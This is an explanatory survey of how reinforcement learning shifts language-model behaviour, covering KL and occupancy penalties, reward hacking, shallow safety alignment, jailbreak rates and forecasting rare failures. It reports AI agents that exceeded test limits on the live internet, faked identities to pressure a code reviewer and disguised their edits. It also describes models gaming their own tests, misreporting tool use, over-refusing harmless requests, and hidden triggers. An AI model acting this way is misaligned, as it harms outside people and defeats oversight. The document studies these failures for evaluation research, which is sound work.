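*Drift No More?* (2025) found that the distance per turn need not grow during a conversation. It compared other models with GPT-4.1 on a controlled task, and the divergence settled at about 15 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 17.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The total distance over the conversation still grows when the distance per turn is stable. The Llama models and GPT-4.1 also had different developers and training data, so these values don't measure how much RL changes a model.

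### Comparing the situations that policies reach

Small differences at each step can greatly change how a long rollout turns out. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making an error it cannot undo, and RL doubles the chance to 2 per cent. Until the error happens, KL(RL‖base) is 0.004 nats per step. Over 100 steps, the chance that the agent makes the error rises from 63 to 87 per cent. If the chances per step were 0.01 and 0.02 per cent and the rollout lasted 10,000 steps, the overall chances of error would be almost the same, but the average distance per step would be a hundred times smaller.

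Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore recommend comparing occupancy measures. The occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state and takes each action there:

$$\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t P_t(s,a)$$

Here P_t(s,a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the discount γ gives later steps less weight. The more common method compares action distributions, the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the same state.

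Laidlaw and colleagues' clearest example comes from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy monitors blood glucose and gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the training reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. They show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at any given moment, so its action distribution stays close to the base policy's, but glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

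The table gives the true reward in this simulator, a traffic simulator and a pandemic simulator. Higher values are better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on action distributions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 |
| KL penalty on state-action occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 |
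| χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

In the glucose simulator, penalising action distributions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Penalising occupancy captured most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. These results favour occupancy, but each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer normally can't observe the true reward. Performance also depends on what the occupancy measure includes. In the traffic simulator, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on action distributions.

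Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on the average action distance per step can guarantee that true reward won't fall. Their proof uses an agent that becomes more likely to move into a bad state it can never leave, like the agent with the irreversible error. If such moves are rare enough at each step, the average distance can be as small as they like while the harm over time remains.

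The total distance doesn't shrink in the same way. In both versions of the error example, KL(RL‖base) over the whole rollout is about 0.17 nats. In general, the KL between two models' occupancy measures cannot exceed the KL between their distributions over whole rollouts, because the occupancy measure is a summary of those rollouts. A small whole-rollout KL therefore limits how differently the two models can distribute their time among situations, while a small per-step average does not.

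For a chatbot that gives a single response, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, which makes the two kinds of comparison equivalent. They expected the two comparisons to diverge once developers trained language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, as many now do.

Occupancy is harder to measure for these agents. Even in simulators, the researchers had to train a separate network to estimate the difference between two occupancy measures. If the state of a language agent is its whole transcript, almost no state occurs twice. An evaluator would first need to group transcripts by features such as which files the agent changed or whom it contacted, and a poor grouping could miss the harmful behaviour.

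### When an occupancy penalty cannot separate hacks from improvements

A useful policy may also need to reach situations that the base policy never did. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether an occupancy penalty could distinguish such a policy from one that exploits a flawed reward. The tests used four gridworlds, simple games on a grid of squares. In one, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but it can flip a switch that makes the training reward for rocks much higher.

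For each game, they trained a safe reference policy in a version without the flaw, a hacking policy on the flawed reward and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy distance from the reference policy, where λ is the penalty strength, to see whether any λ would give the ideal policy the highest score of the three.

Sometimes no value of λ makes the ideal policy score highest. Suppose that the flawed reward is 40 for the reference policy, 60 for the ideal policy and 100 for the hacking policy, and that the ideal and hacking policies are at distances of 2 and 3 from the reference. The ideal policy then beats the reference only if λ is below 10, and the hacking policy only if λ is above 40.

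The test was repeated with ten random seeds and two ways of turning the trained networks into policies. "Soft" policies choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated value, and "greedy" policies take the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random actions. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable λ existed.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
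|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty often failed because doing the task well also meant moving far from the reference. But Opryshko and colleagues only ranked three existing policies. Training with the penalty might have found another policy that improved on the reference without hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with occupancy penalties on a tomato-watering game from the same collection, and their best version scored 9.17 on the true reward, compared with 5.86 for the base policy. The studies used different reference policies, which could also explain the different results.

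The gridworld results show that a large occupancy distance does not by itself indicate misconduct, because an agent that has learned to finish difficult tasks will also spend its time differently from its base model.

### Cheap departures in novel situations

A base model that imitates people can still give some probability to actions they would never take, and RL can make those actions more common. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this adds little KL divergence in situations unlike anything in the training data, because the base model's predictions of what people would do there are necessarily uncertain.

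They prove this for an idealised base model that uses every computable explanation of the behaviour in its data and gives shorter explanations more initial weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of description. Any explanation that has predicted people's behaviour well so far has a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will start maximising the agent's reward. Because the event hasn't occurred, the data fit both equally well. The variant only starts with less weight because it takes longer to describe.

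If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the base model gives it a probability of roughly one in a million. An RL agent that makes the switch certain therefore adds about 14 nats to its KL from the base model. After the switch, the twin predicts everything the agent does, so further actions add almost nothing. Under the theorem, whenever an unprecedented event occurs, some policy can obtain nearly the maximum reward from then on while its total KL from the base stays below a limit. The limit depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, but not directly on how long the agent continues to act or how much human behaviour the base model has learned from.

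The researchers fear that the only way to get near-maximal reward is to take control of the reward process. If they are right, near-maximal reward would be dangerous, and the demonstrators' good behaviour would give no protection, because the twin matches it perfectly until the event.

The idealised model is impossible to build, and the theorem shows that a harmful policy exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it. Real language models may also generalise from human behaviour in ways that make such switches much less probable. The argument is still relevant to long rollouts, because an agent that runs longer has more chances to meet something new, and a one-time switch adds no more KL in a rollout of 50,000 tokens than in one of 500.

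Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model that considers several plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The model uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among those considered, a limit on KL from this model is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model at scale.

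### The silent teacher

They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available pretrained model. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. For each of the student's replies, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model rated it. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The agent's design capped KL(RL‖base) over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats, instead of penalizing it.

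The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies before the conversation ended. The agents used most of their distance budget at the start, on making silence likely. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral also gave further empty turns a higher probability, so continuing the pattern added little distance. The agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted in even more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the agents with that budget stayed silent less reliably.

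The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations between a teacher and a student would look like this. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from real teachers, since ln(22,000) is about 10, even though it stays within 10 nats of the model trained to predict them. When they used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts, it rated the base model's above the 10-nat agents' in 85 per cent of cases and above the 20-nat agents' in 89 per cent.

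Making the conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average distance per token but didn't make the agent behave more like the base model. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. Silence is also harmless compared with the behaviour in the theorem. The researchers acknowledge they did not confirm that the best policies for a reward are generally simple, but they did show that an agent can use a modest KL budget to make an early change that affects the rest of a rollout.

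### Unsanctioned actions in a cyber evaluation

Evaluators can also count how often agents do something harmful in long rollouts, without measuring KL. The UK AI Security Institute published such a count in August 2026, after some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the limits of the test.

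| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the code's reviewer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

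The overall rate of 8 per cent applies to unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

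The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. How common the behaviour looked would therefore depend heavily on whether it was measured per run, per action or per token.

The institute did not run the pre-RL versions of these models, so the count cannot show how much RL contributed. A purely pretrained model might fail to use the tools, so its good record would reflect a lack of ability. A checkpoint from just before RL that could already operate as an agent would make a fairer comparison. Researchers would need to run it from the start to see how often it reached similar situations, and also start it at the points where the other agents broke the rules to see what it would do.

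## What do harmful and adversarial prompts show?

Developers may want a large distance on harmful requests, because a purely pretrained model will often comply with them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two pretrained models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the responses. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent and Gemma-7B to 85.4 per cent. For the versions with safety training, the rates were 0 and 2.1 per cent.

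As with the MATH-500 scores, these rates set a minimum for the distance. KL(safety-trained‖base) must be at least about 1.16 nats per response for Llama and 1.79 for Gemma. By the same calculation, a safety-trained model within 0.1 nats of Llama-2-7B on these prompts would still give harmful answers at least 47 per cent of the time, so its safety training would have failed.

KL measures how much the behaviour changed but not in which direction, so a large distance doesn't mean that the RL training succeeded. If a base model complies with half of all harmful requests, models that comply with 10 per cent and 90 per cent can both be 0.37 nats from it. An evaluator therefore needs to report the rate of harmful responses alongside the distance, and to measure both on harmful prompts, which are usually too rare in a general set of prompts to affect its average much.

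### Distance at each position in a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues also measured where in a response the two models differ. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a harmful answer to each instruction, then calculated KL(safety-trained‖base) at every token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. They call this "shallow safety alignment" and credit several earlier papers with similar observations. Both safety-trained models had gone through SFT and RL from human feedback (RLHF), so the measured divergence is the combined effect of the two stages.

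Neither of the compared models wrote these answers, so the distances measured along them don't add up to a response-level KL. This matters because a safety-trained model rarely begins a harmful answer on its own. For example, a base model might begin a harmful answer in 70 per cent of responses and finish 99 per cent of those. Two safety-trained models might each begin a harmful answer in only 0.1 per cent of responses. Once it has begun, the "shallow" model finishes as often as the base model does, while the "deep" model nearly always stops.

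| Safety-trained model | Finishes a harmful answer once begun | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 99% | 1.195 | 4.22 |
| Deep | 1% | 1.200 | 7.38 |

KL(trained‖base), the direction that RL usually penalises, is almost the same for the two trained models, because their own responses almost never reach the point where the models differ. Text from the base model often reaches it, as do the fixed harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used.

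They then tried to make the safety training deeper by using SFT to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This increased its divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers, which they count as a good sign. In eight tests covering three kinds of attack, the original chat model gave harmful responses 36.5 to 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 to 19.0 per cent after the extra training. The model's win rate on a general benchmark fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

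### Why the opening changes most

A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained Llama model's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, and the pretrained Gemma model's rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. As with the openings that trigger reasoning, the base models had already learned how to continue text that starts this way.

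Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based safety training concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. A standard identity in RL helps to explain this. Let V_t be the expected harm of a response given its first t tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (V_t-V_{t-1})\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

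Each token therefore counts in proportion to how much it changes the expected harm. In the pretrained Llama model, the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" lowers the expected harm from 0.686 to 0.021. The rest of the response can lower it by at most another 0.021, even if it is hundreds of tokens long.

RL also gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model nearly always refuses, its own responses almost never contain such an opening, so the reward can't penalise what would follow. SFT gives little practice either, because people don't naturally write examples that begin to comply and then refuse.

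In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation for SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses fixed pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Lyu and colleagues found that pretrained Llama models predict the next token of a refusal, or of a harmful answer, much more confidently after the first few tokens. SFT changes a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The score of a token at 0.99 therefore changes one-fiftieth as much as the score of a token at 0.5.

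Their theorem does not cover RL, and it assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. They acknowledge that the measured probabilities match this assumption only loosely, and they argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. But a token with probability 0.5 still receives half of the maximum push, so the theorem may explain only part of the pattern.

The cause may also lie in the training data. Qi, Qiu and colleagues find in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the cause is instead the structure of the loss, in which early tokens influence every later prediction, and applies this explanation to SFT, RLHF and DPO.

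But the same pattern can appear between two models with identical weights. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself whose prompt included safety instructions. On 500 harmful examples, with responses written by the model without the instructions, the divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after token 30. Only the prompt differed, so training between the two could not have caused the spike. However, Qwen3 had already gone through post-training, which may have made the course of its responses depend on the early tokens. The researchers then trained models to match the copy with safety instructions, using distillation on the models' own responses rather than RL with a reward.

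The divergence can also peak later if the model's decision comes later in its output. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model generates an assessment of the conversation and then a token that records its decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then gradually disappears.

### RL that changes more than the opening

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an RL method whose effect on harmful prompts lasts well beyond the opening of the response. They started mainly from DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which already wrote out their reasoning. After a short round of SFT on 100 prompts, they trained the models with GRPO. A grading model rewarded responses that assessed the request's safety in their reasoning, kept the reasoning and answer harmless and consistent with each other,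 and included useful advice when refusing.

Sun and colleagues found that KL(RL‖base) was high across token positions on safety data and very low on general data. They plot these results as curves but don't give numerical values, the ratio between the two, or the size of the model. This is direct evidence, though from only one method, that safety training with RL can have a large effect on one class of prompts and a small effect on others.

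The training method plausibly explains both curves. The reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, so a stock refusal at the start was not enough to earn the full reward. To protect other abilities, the researchers also trained on mathematics, code and general questions. Whenever a safety update would have lowered the reward on those tasks, they removed the conflicting part of the update.

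Safety training also changed how the model responded to harmless requests that look harmful, even though the distance on general data was low. On three tests of such requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent on average. It refused 47.7 per cent after safety training without examples of such requests, and 22.3 per cent when the training included them. Some of the change on harmful prompts had therefore spread to prompts where developers wanted the model to stay as it was.

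SFT accounts for some of the improvement in safety, and its share varies between models. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses from 52.1 to 56.9 per cent, and GRPO then raised it to 99.0. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT alone raised the rate from 32.9 to 89.5 per cent. If the distance between the original and final models were used to measure the effect of RL, it would also include the effect of SFT.

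### Distance from a safe model or an unsafe one

What a small distance means for safety also depends on the model used for comparison. *SafeCOMM* (2025) studied models trained on telecommunications data with SFT. On harmful prompts, their predictions differed from those of their unaligned base models in the first few tokens, but quickly became similar. Here a small distance is a bad sign, because the trained models may start to refuse and then comply.

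*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) compares the fine-tuned model with the model before further fine-tuning, and links a small distance in the early tokens to greater safety. Qi and colleagues used the same idea to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat during fine-tuning on harmless data. Ordinary SFT on dialogue summarisation raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. When they strongly limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. For Gemma, ordinary SFT on the same data hardly changed the rate, so there was little increase for the restriction to prevent.

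These experiments all used SFT, but the same ambiguity can arise in RL. Developers want the distance on harmful requests to stay small when RL on mathematics starts from a model that already refuses them, but to be large when the RL is safety training and starts from a model that complies. If they measure distance from the pretrained model in both cases, the distance on harmful prompts could shrink during mathematics training because the model is losing its refusals.

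### Preference training that weakened refusals

Training on human or AI preferences can also make a model more compliant. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports an example in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that the preceding SFT checkpoint had refused. DPO trained the model on a fixed preference dataset, rather than on its own responses as in online RL.

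The change appeared when a harmful request came with an instruction about length or format. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 such prompts from a large collection of real conversations and sampled 100 responses to each. The rate of harmful responses rose sharply between the two checkpoints, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version. Without the extra instruction, both checkpoints refused, so a test of only plain harmful requests could have missed the problem.

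The researchers traced much of the behaviour to the preference data. In many of the most influential pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. They changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint each time.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
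| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in the most suspect pairs | 78% |
| Remove responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Online RL could have the same problem if its reward favoured following instructions over refusing, but this experiment didn't test that. The researchers also didn't measure KL between the checkpoints.

### Averages and worst-case searches

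Testing a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts estimates its average behavior on similar requests. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat gives no harmful answers to a set of 330 instructions, but this result applies to real use only to the extent that users send requests like those 330.

An adversarial search looks for inputs that make a particular model fail. In one of the attack tests by Qi and colleagues, the same Llama model gave harmful responses to 36.5 per cent of those instructions. That is the search's success rate at one level of effort, and a stronger search might succeed more often. It doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would receive a harmful answer.

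The measured rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on how many attempts a tester makes. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and that attempts are independent. Testers would get a harmful answer from the same model on 1 per cent of requests with one attempt each, but on about 63 per cent with 100 attempts each. To estimate real harm, a developer would also need to know how many people search for failures and how persistent they are.

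A worst-case search for harmful behaviour is also different from a search for the largest distance. When an attack succeeds against a safety-trained model, the model may be behaving like its pretrained base, which would have complied anyway, so the distance on that prompt could be small. In the OLMo case, the dangerous prompts were ones on which training had changed the response. A search only for large distances could find failures like OLMo's but miss those where the model behaves like its base. It could also miss misbehaviour that a model was trained to show on a trigger, because the distance is large only if the comparison model lacks the trigger.

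Some test sets are fixed collections of prompts that people or models wrote earlier to get around safety training. The result on such a set is still an average, even though every prompt in it is adversarial. A model can do well on the set and still fail against a search that adapts to its responses.

### Plain and adversarial prompts compared

Published distances that separate plain harmful prompts from adversarial ones are hard to find. Fu and colleagues used 250 of each but combined them in their curve. Sun and colleagues report the rate of safe responses for each kind of prompt, which is enough to calculate a minimum distance for each.

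The plain prompts in the table come from StrongReject, and the 250 adversarial prompts come from WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after the full training, followed by the smallest response-level KL(RL‖base) consistent with the change. The first three models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

| Model | Plain, safe responses | Minimum KL (nats) | Adversarial, safe responses | Minimum KL (nats) |
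|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.9 → 99.4 | 1.07 | 56.0 → 98.0 | 0.49 |
| 7B | 52.1 → 99.0 | 0.60 | 53.2 → 98.4 | 0.55 |
| 14B | 76.7 → 100 | 0.27 | 56.0 → 100 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 99.0 → 100 | 0.01 | 84.0 → 100 | 0.17 |

The smallest model had to change more on plain harmful prompts than on adversarial ones, while the reverse was true for the 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3. Qwen3 already responded safely to nearly all the plain requests, so it could become fully safe on them with hardly any change. A small distance on plain harmful prompts is a bad sign for a model that initially complied with such requests, but weak evidence about one that already refused them.

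The actual distances could be many times larger than these minimums, especially since SAVeR² changes the reasoning as well as the outcome. The two sets also contain different requests, which could explain some of the differences between the columns. StrongReject allows a fairer comparison, because Sun and colleagues tested the same requests in plain form and in two adversarial versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the minimum is 0.60 nats for the plain requests and 0.72 and 0.67 for the adversarial versions. Using both models to score the RL-trained model's responses to all three versions would show whether the actual distances are as similar.

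## How can large differences on rare prompts be found before deployment?

A random set of test prompts will often contain no examples of a rare class of prompts. If a class makes up a share w of traffic, the chance that n random prompts include at least one example is 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ. For a class that makes up one prompt in 10,000, a set of 1,000 random prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of including an example.

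The average distance on such a set is almost certain to be wrong. In the earlier example of a 50-nat difference confined to such a class, the true average is 0.005 nats. About nine times in ten, the evaluator will draw no rare prompts and report zero. If the set contains one, the average will be 0.05 nats, ten times too high.

Counting bad responses is no easier. If a model misbehaves in a share r of responses, the chance that n independent responses are all clean is about e^(−rn). To rule out the rate r with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be below 5 per cent, which requires a clean sample of at least about 3/r responses.

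| Rate to rule out | Clean responses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Evaluators need far fewer responses to find a rare difference if they can sample directly from the class of prompts where it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 per cent of prompts in a class that makes up one prompt in 10,000. An evaluator who samples ordinary traffic needs about 600,000 responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If all the prompts come from that class, 59 responses are enough. Most methods for finding rare differences are designed to bring the first number closer to the second.

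### Errors in the distance on each prompt

Evaluators also have to estimate the KL divergence on each prompt, because they can't sum over every possible response. The simplest method is the log-ratio estimate used for the KL penalty, but it works badly when the difference lies in rare tokens. If RL raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the true divergence at that position is 0.08 nats, but the sampled log-ratio is −0.01 in 99% of responses and 9.2 in the other 1%.

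Amini and colleagues reduce this noise by using the chain rule. They still sample responses, but at each position they calculate the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. In the example, every response that reached the position would give 0.08. This estimate is correct on average, never negative and never noisier than the simple one. It requires the full next-token probabilities from both models, which outside evaluators often can't get.

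The paper tested the estimators on a small GPT-2 model before and after preference training to write positive film reviews. The average distance across 512 prompts was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for the paper's estimator, which therefore needs about half as many responses for the same precision.

A popular alternative adds base/RL − 1 to each log-ratio, where base/RL is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response. This also prevents negative estimates, but it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The ratio becomes very large when the trained model produces a response that was much more probable before training. Because this happened more on some prompts than others, an evaluator comparing classes of prompts with this estimator could mistake noise for a real difference.

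The error on a single prompt is much larger than the error in the average. If the 0.16 applies to the average over all 512 prompts, as seems likely, the error on a typical prompt is about 3.6 nats. Errors of this size can mislead evaluators who are searching for the prompts with the largest distances. Among 10,000 prompts with the same true distance, the highest estimate would be about 14 nats too high by chance alone, assuming normally distributed errors. Evaluators should therefore measure the highest-scoring prompts again with fresh responses, though no estimator can correct for prompts missing from the set.

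### Sampling each class of prompts separately

Stratified sampling ensures that the sample includes rare classes of prompts. The evaluator divides prompts into classes, draws a fixed number from each, and weights the results by each class's share of real traffic. In the invented example below, the evaluator draws 1,000 prompts from each of three classes and samples one response per prompt.

| Class | Share of traffic | Average distance (nats per response) | Contribution to overall average | Responses with cheating |
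|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95% | 2 | 1.900 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Other coding tasks | 4.99% | 12 | 0.599 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Coding tasks where the model can edit its own tests | 0.01% | 60 | 0.006 | 50 of 1,000 |

The weighted average is 2.5 nats. Without the weights it would be 24.7 nats, which does not describe any real population of users. The weighted average barely reflects the third class, so the evaluator also needs to report each class separately. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would have had only a 26 per cent chance of including any prompts from the third class.

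The estimated overall rate of cheating is 0.01 per cent of 5 per cent, or 5 responses per million. But finding no cheating in 1,000 responses from each of the other classes rules out only rates above 0.3 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with an overall rate of about 3,000 per million, nearly all of it in classes where the evaluator saw no cheating. Stratified sampling measures a rare class well if someone has thought of it, but it needs as many samples as before to show that the common classes are safe.

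Evaluators can also use a warning sign to choose which conversations to examine. Researchers at OpenAI use AI judges to flag production conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and find that these are roughly twice as likely to contain problems. Doubling the rate halves the number of conversations to check, but finding a one-in-100,000 problem would still require checking about 150,000. The reduction is much larger when a filter selects nearly all the relevant cases and few others.

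### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts in a sample

A prompt that produces no bad responses in a test can still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt, calling it the elicitation probability, and use it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

They then examine how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

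$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi+b$$

Extreme value theory partly justifies this form, known as a Gumbel tail, because the upper tails of many distributions have it. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n. For the original probabilities, this means that −ln Q(n) changes as a power of n. The table shows an invented case in which −ln Q(n) halves with every tenfold increase in n.

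| One prompt in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

An evaluator with 1,000 prompts could measure the values in the first two rows but would probably never see the behaviour. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce it about 14 per cent of the time.

Many low probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one response will show it is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it separately from the risk on the worst prompt.

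The main experiments tested whether two Claude models and their base models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword instead of sampling complete responses.

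Forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average, though in many of these cases the forecast and the true value would both be tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

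The approach also worked fairly well on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had pushed this probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options also may not match what it would do as an agent.

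All the forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this assumption fails, and they note that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for models. The ten prompts that determine the line may also not reveal a separate group of much riskier prompts. For example, if a model inserts security flaws only when the year is 2024, its behaviour on prompts from 2023 may show no upward trend to extrapolate.

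The method predicts how often a model misbehaves, but not how much RL contributed. To measure RL's contribution, a developer could make the same forecast for the model before and after RL. If the forecast curve rose faster for the RL-trained model, RL would have made misbehavior more likely on the riskiest prompts, even if neither model misbehaved during the test.

### Replaying real conversations

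Developers can make test prompts resemble those in deployment by taking them from earlier users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations from one version of ChatGPT, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next version write the reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments.

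For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. On the comparable cases, it was right 12 times out of 13, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, were right 7 times.

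The predicted rates were less impressive, because assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version did about as well overall. This was partly because many rates barely changed. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, since changes in the conversations alone would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

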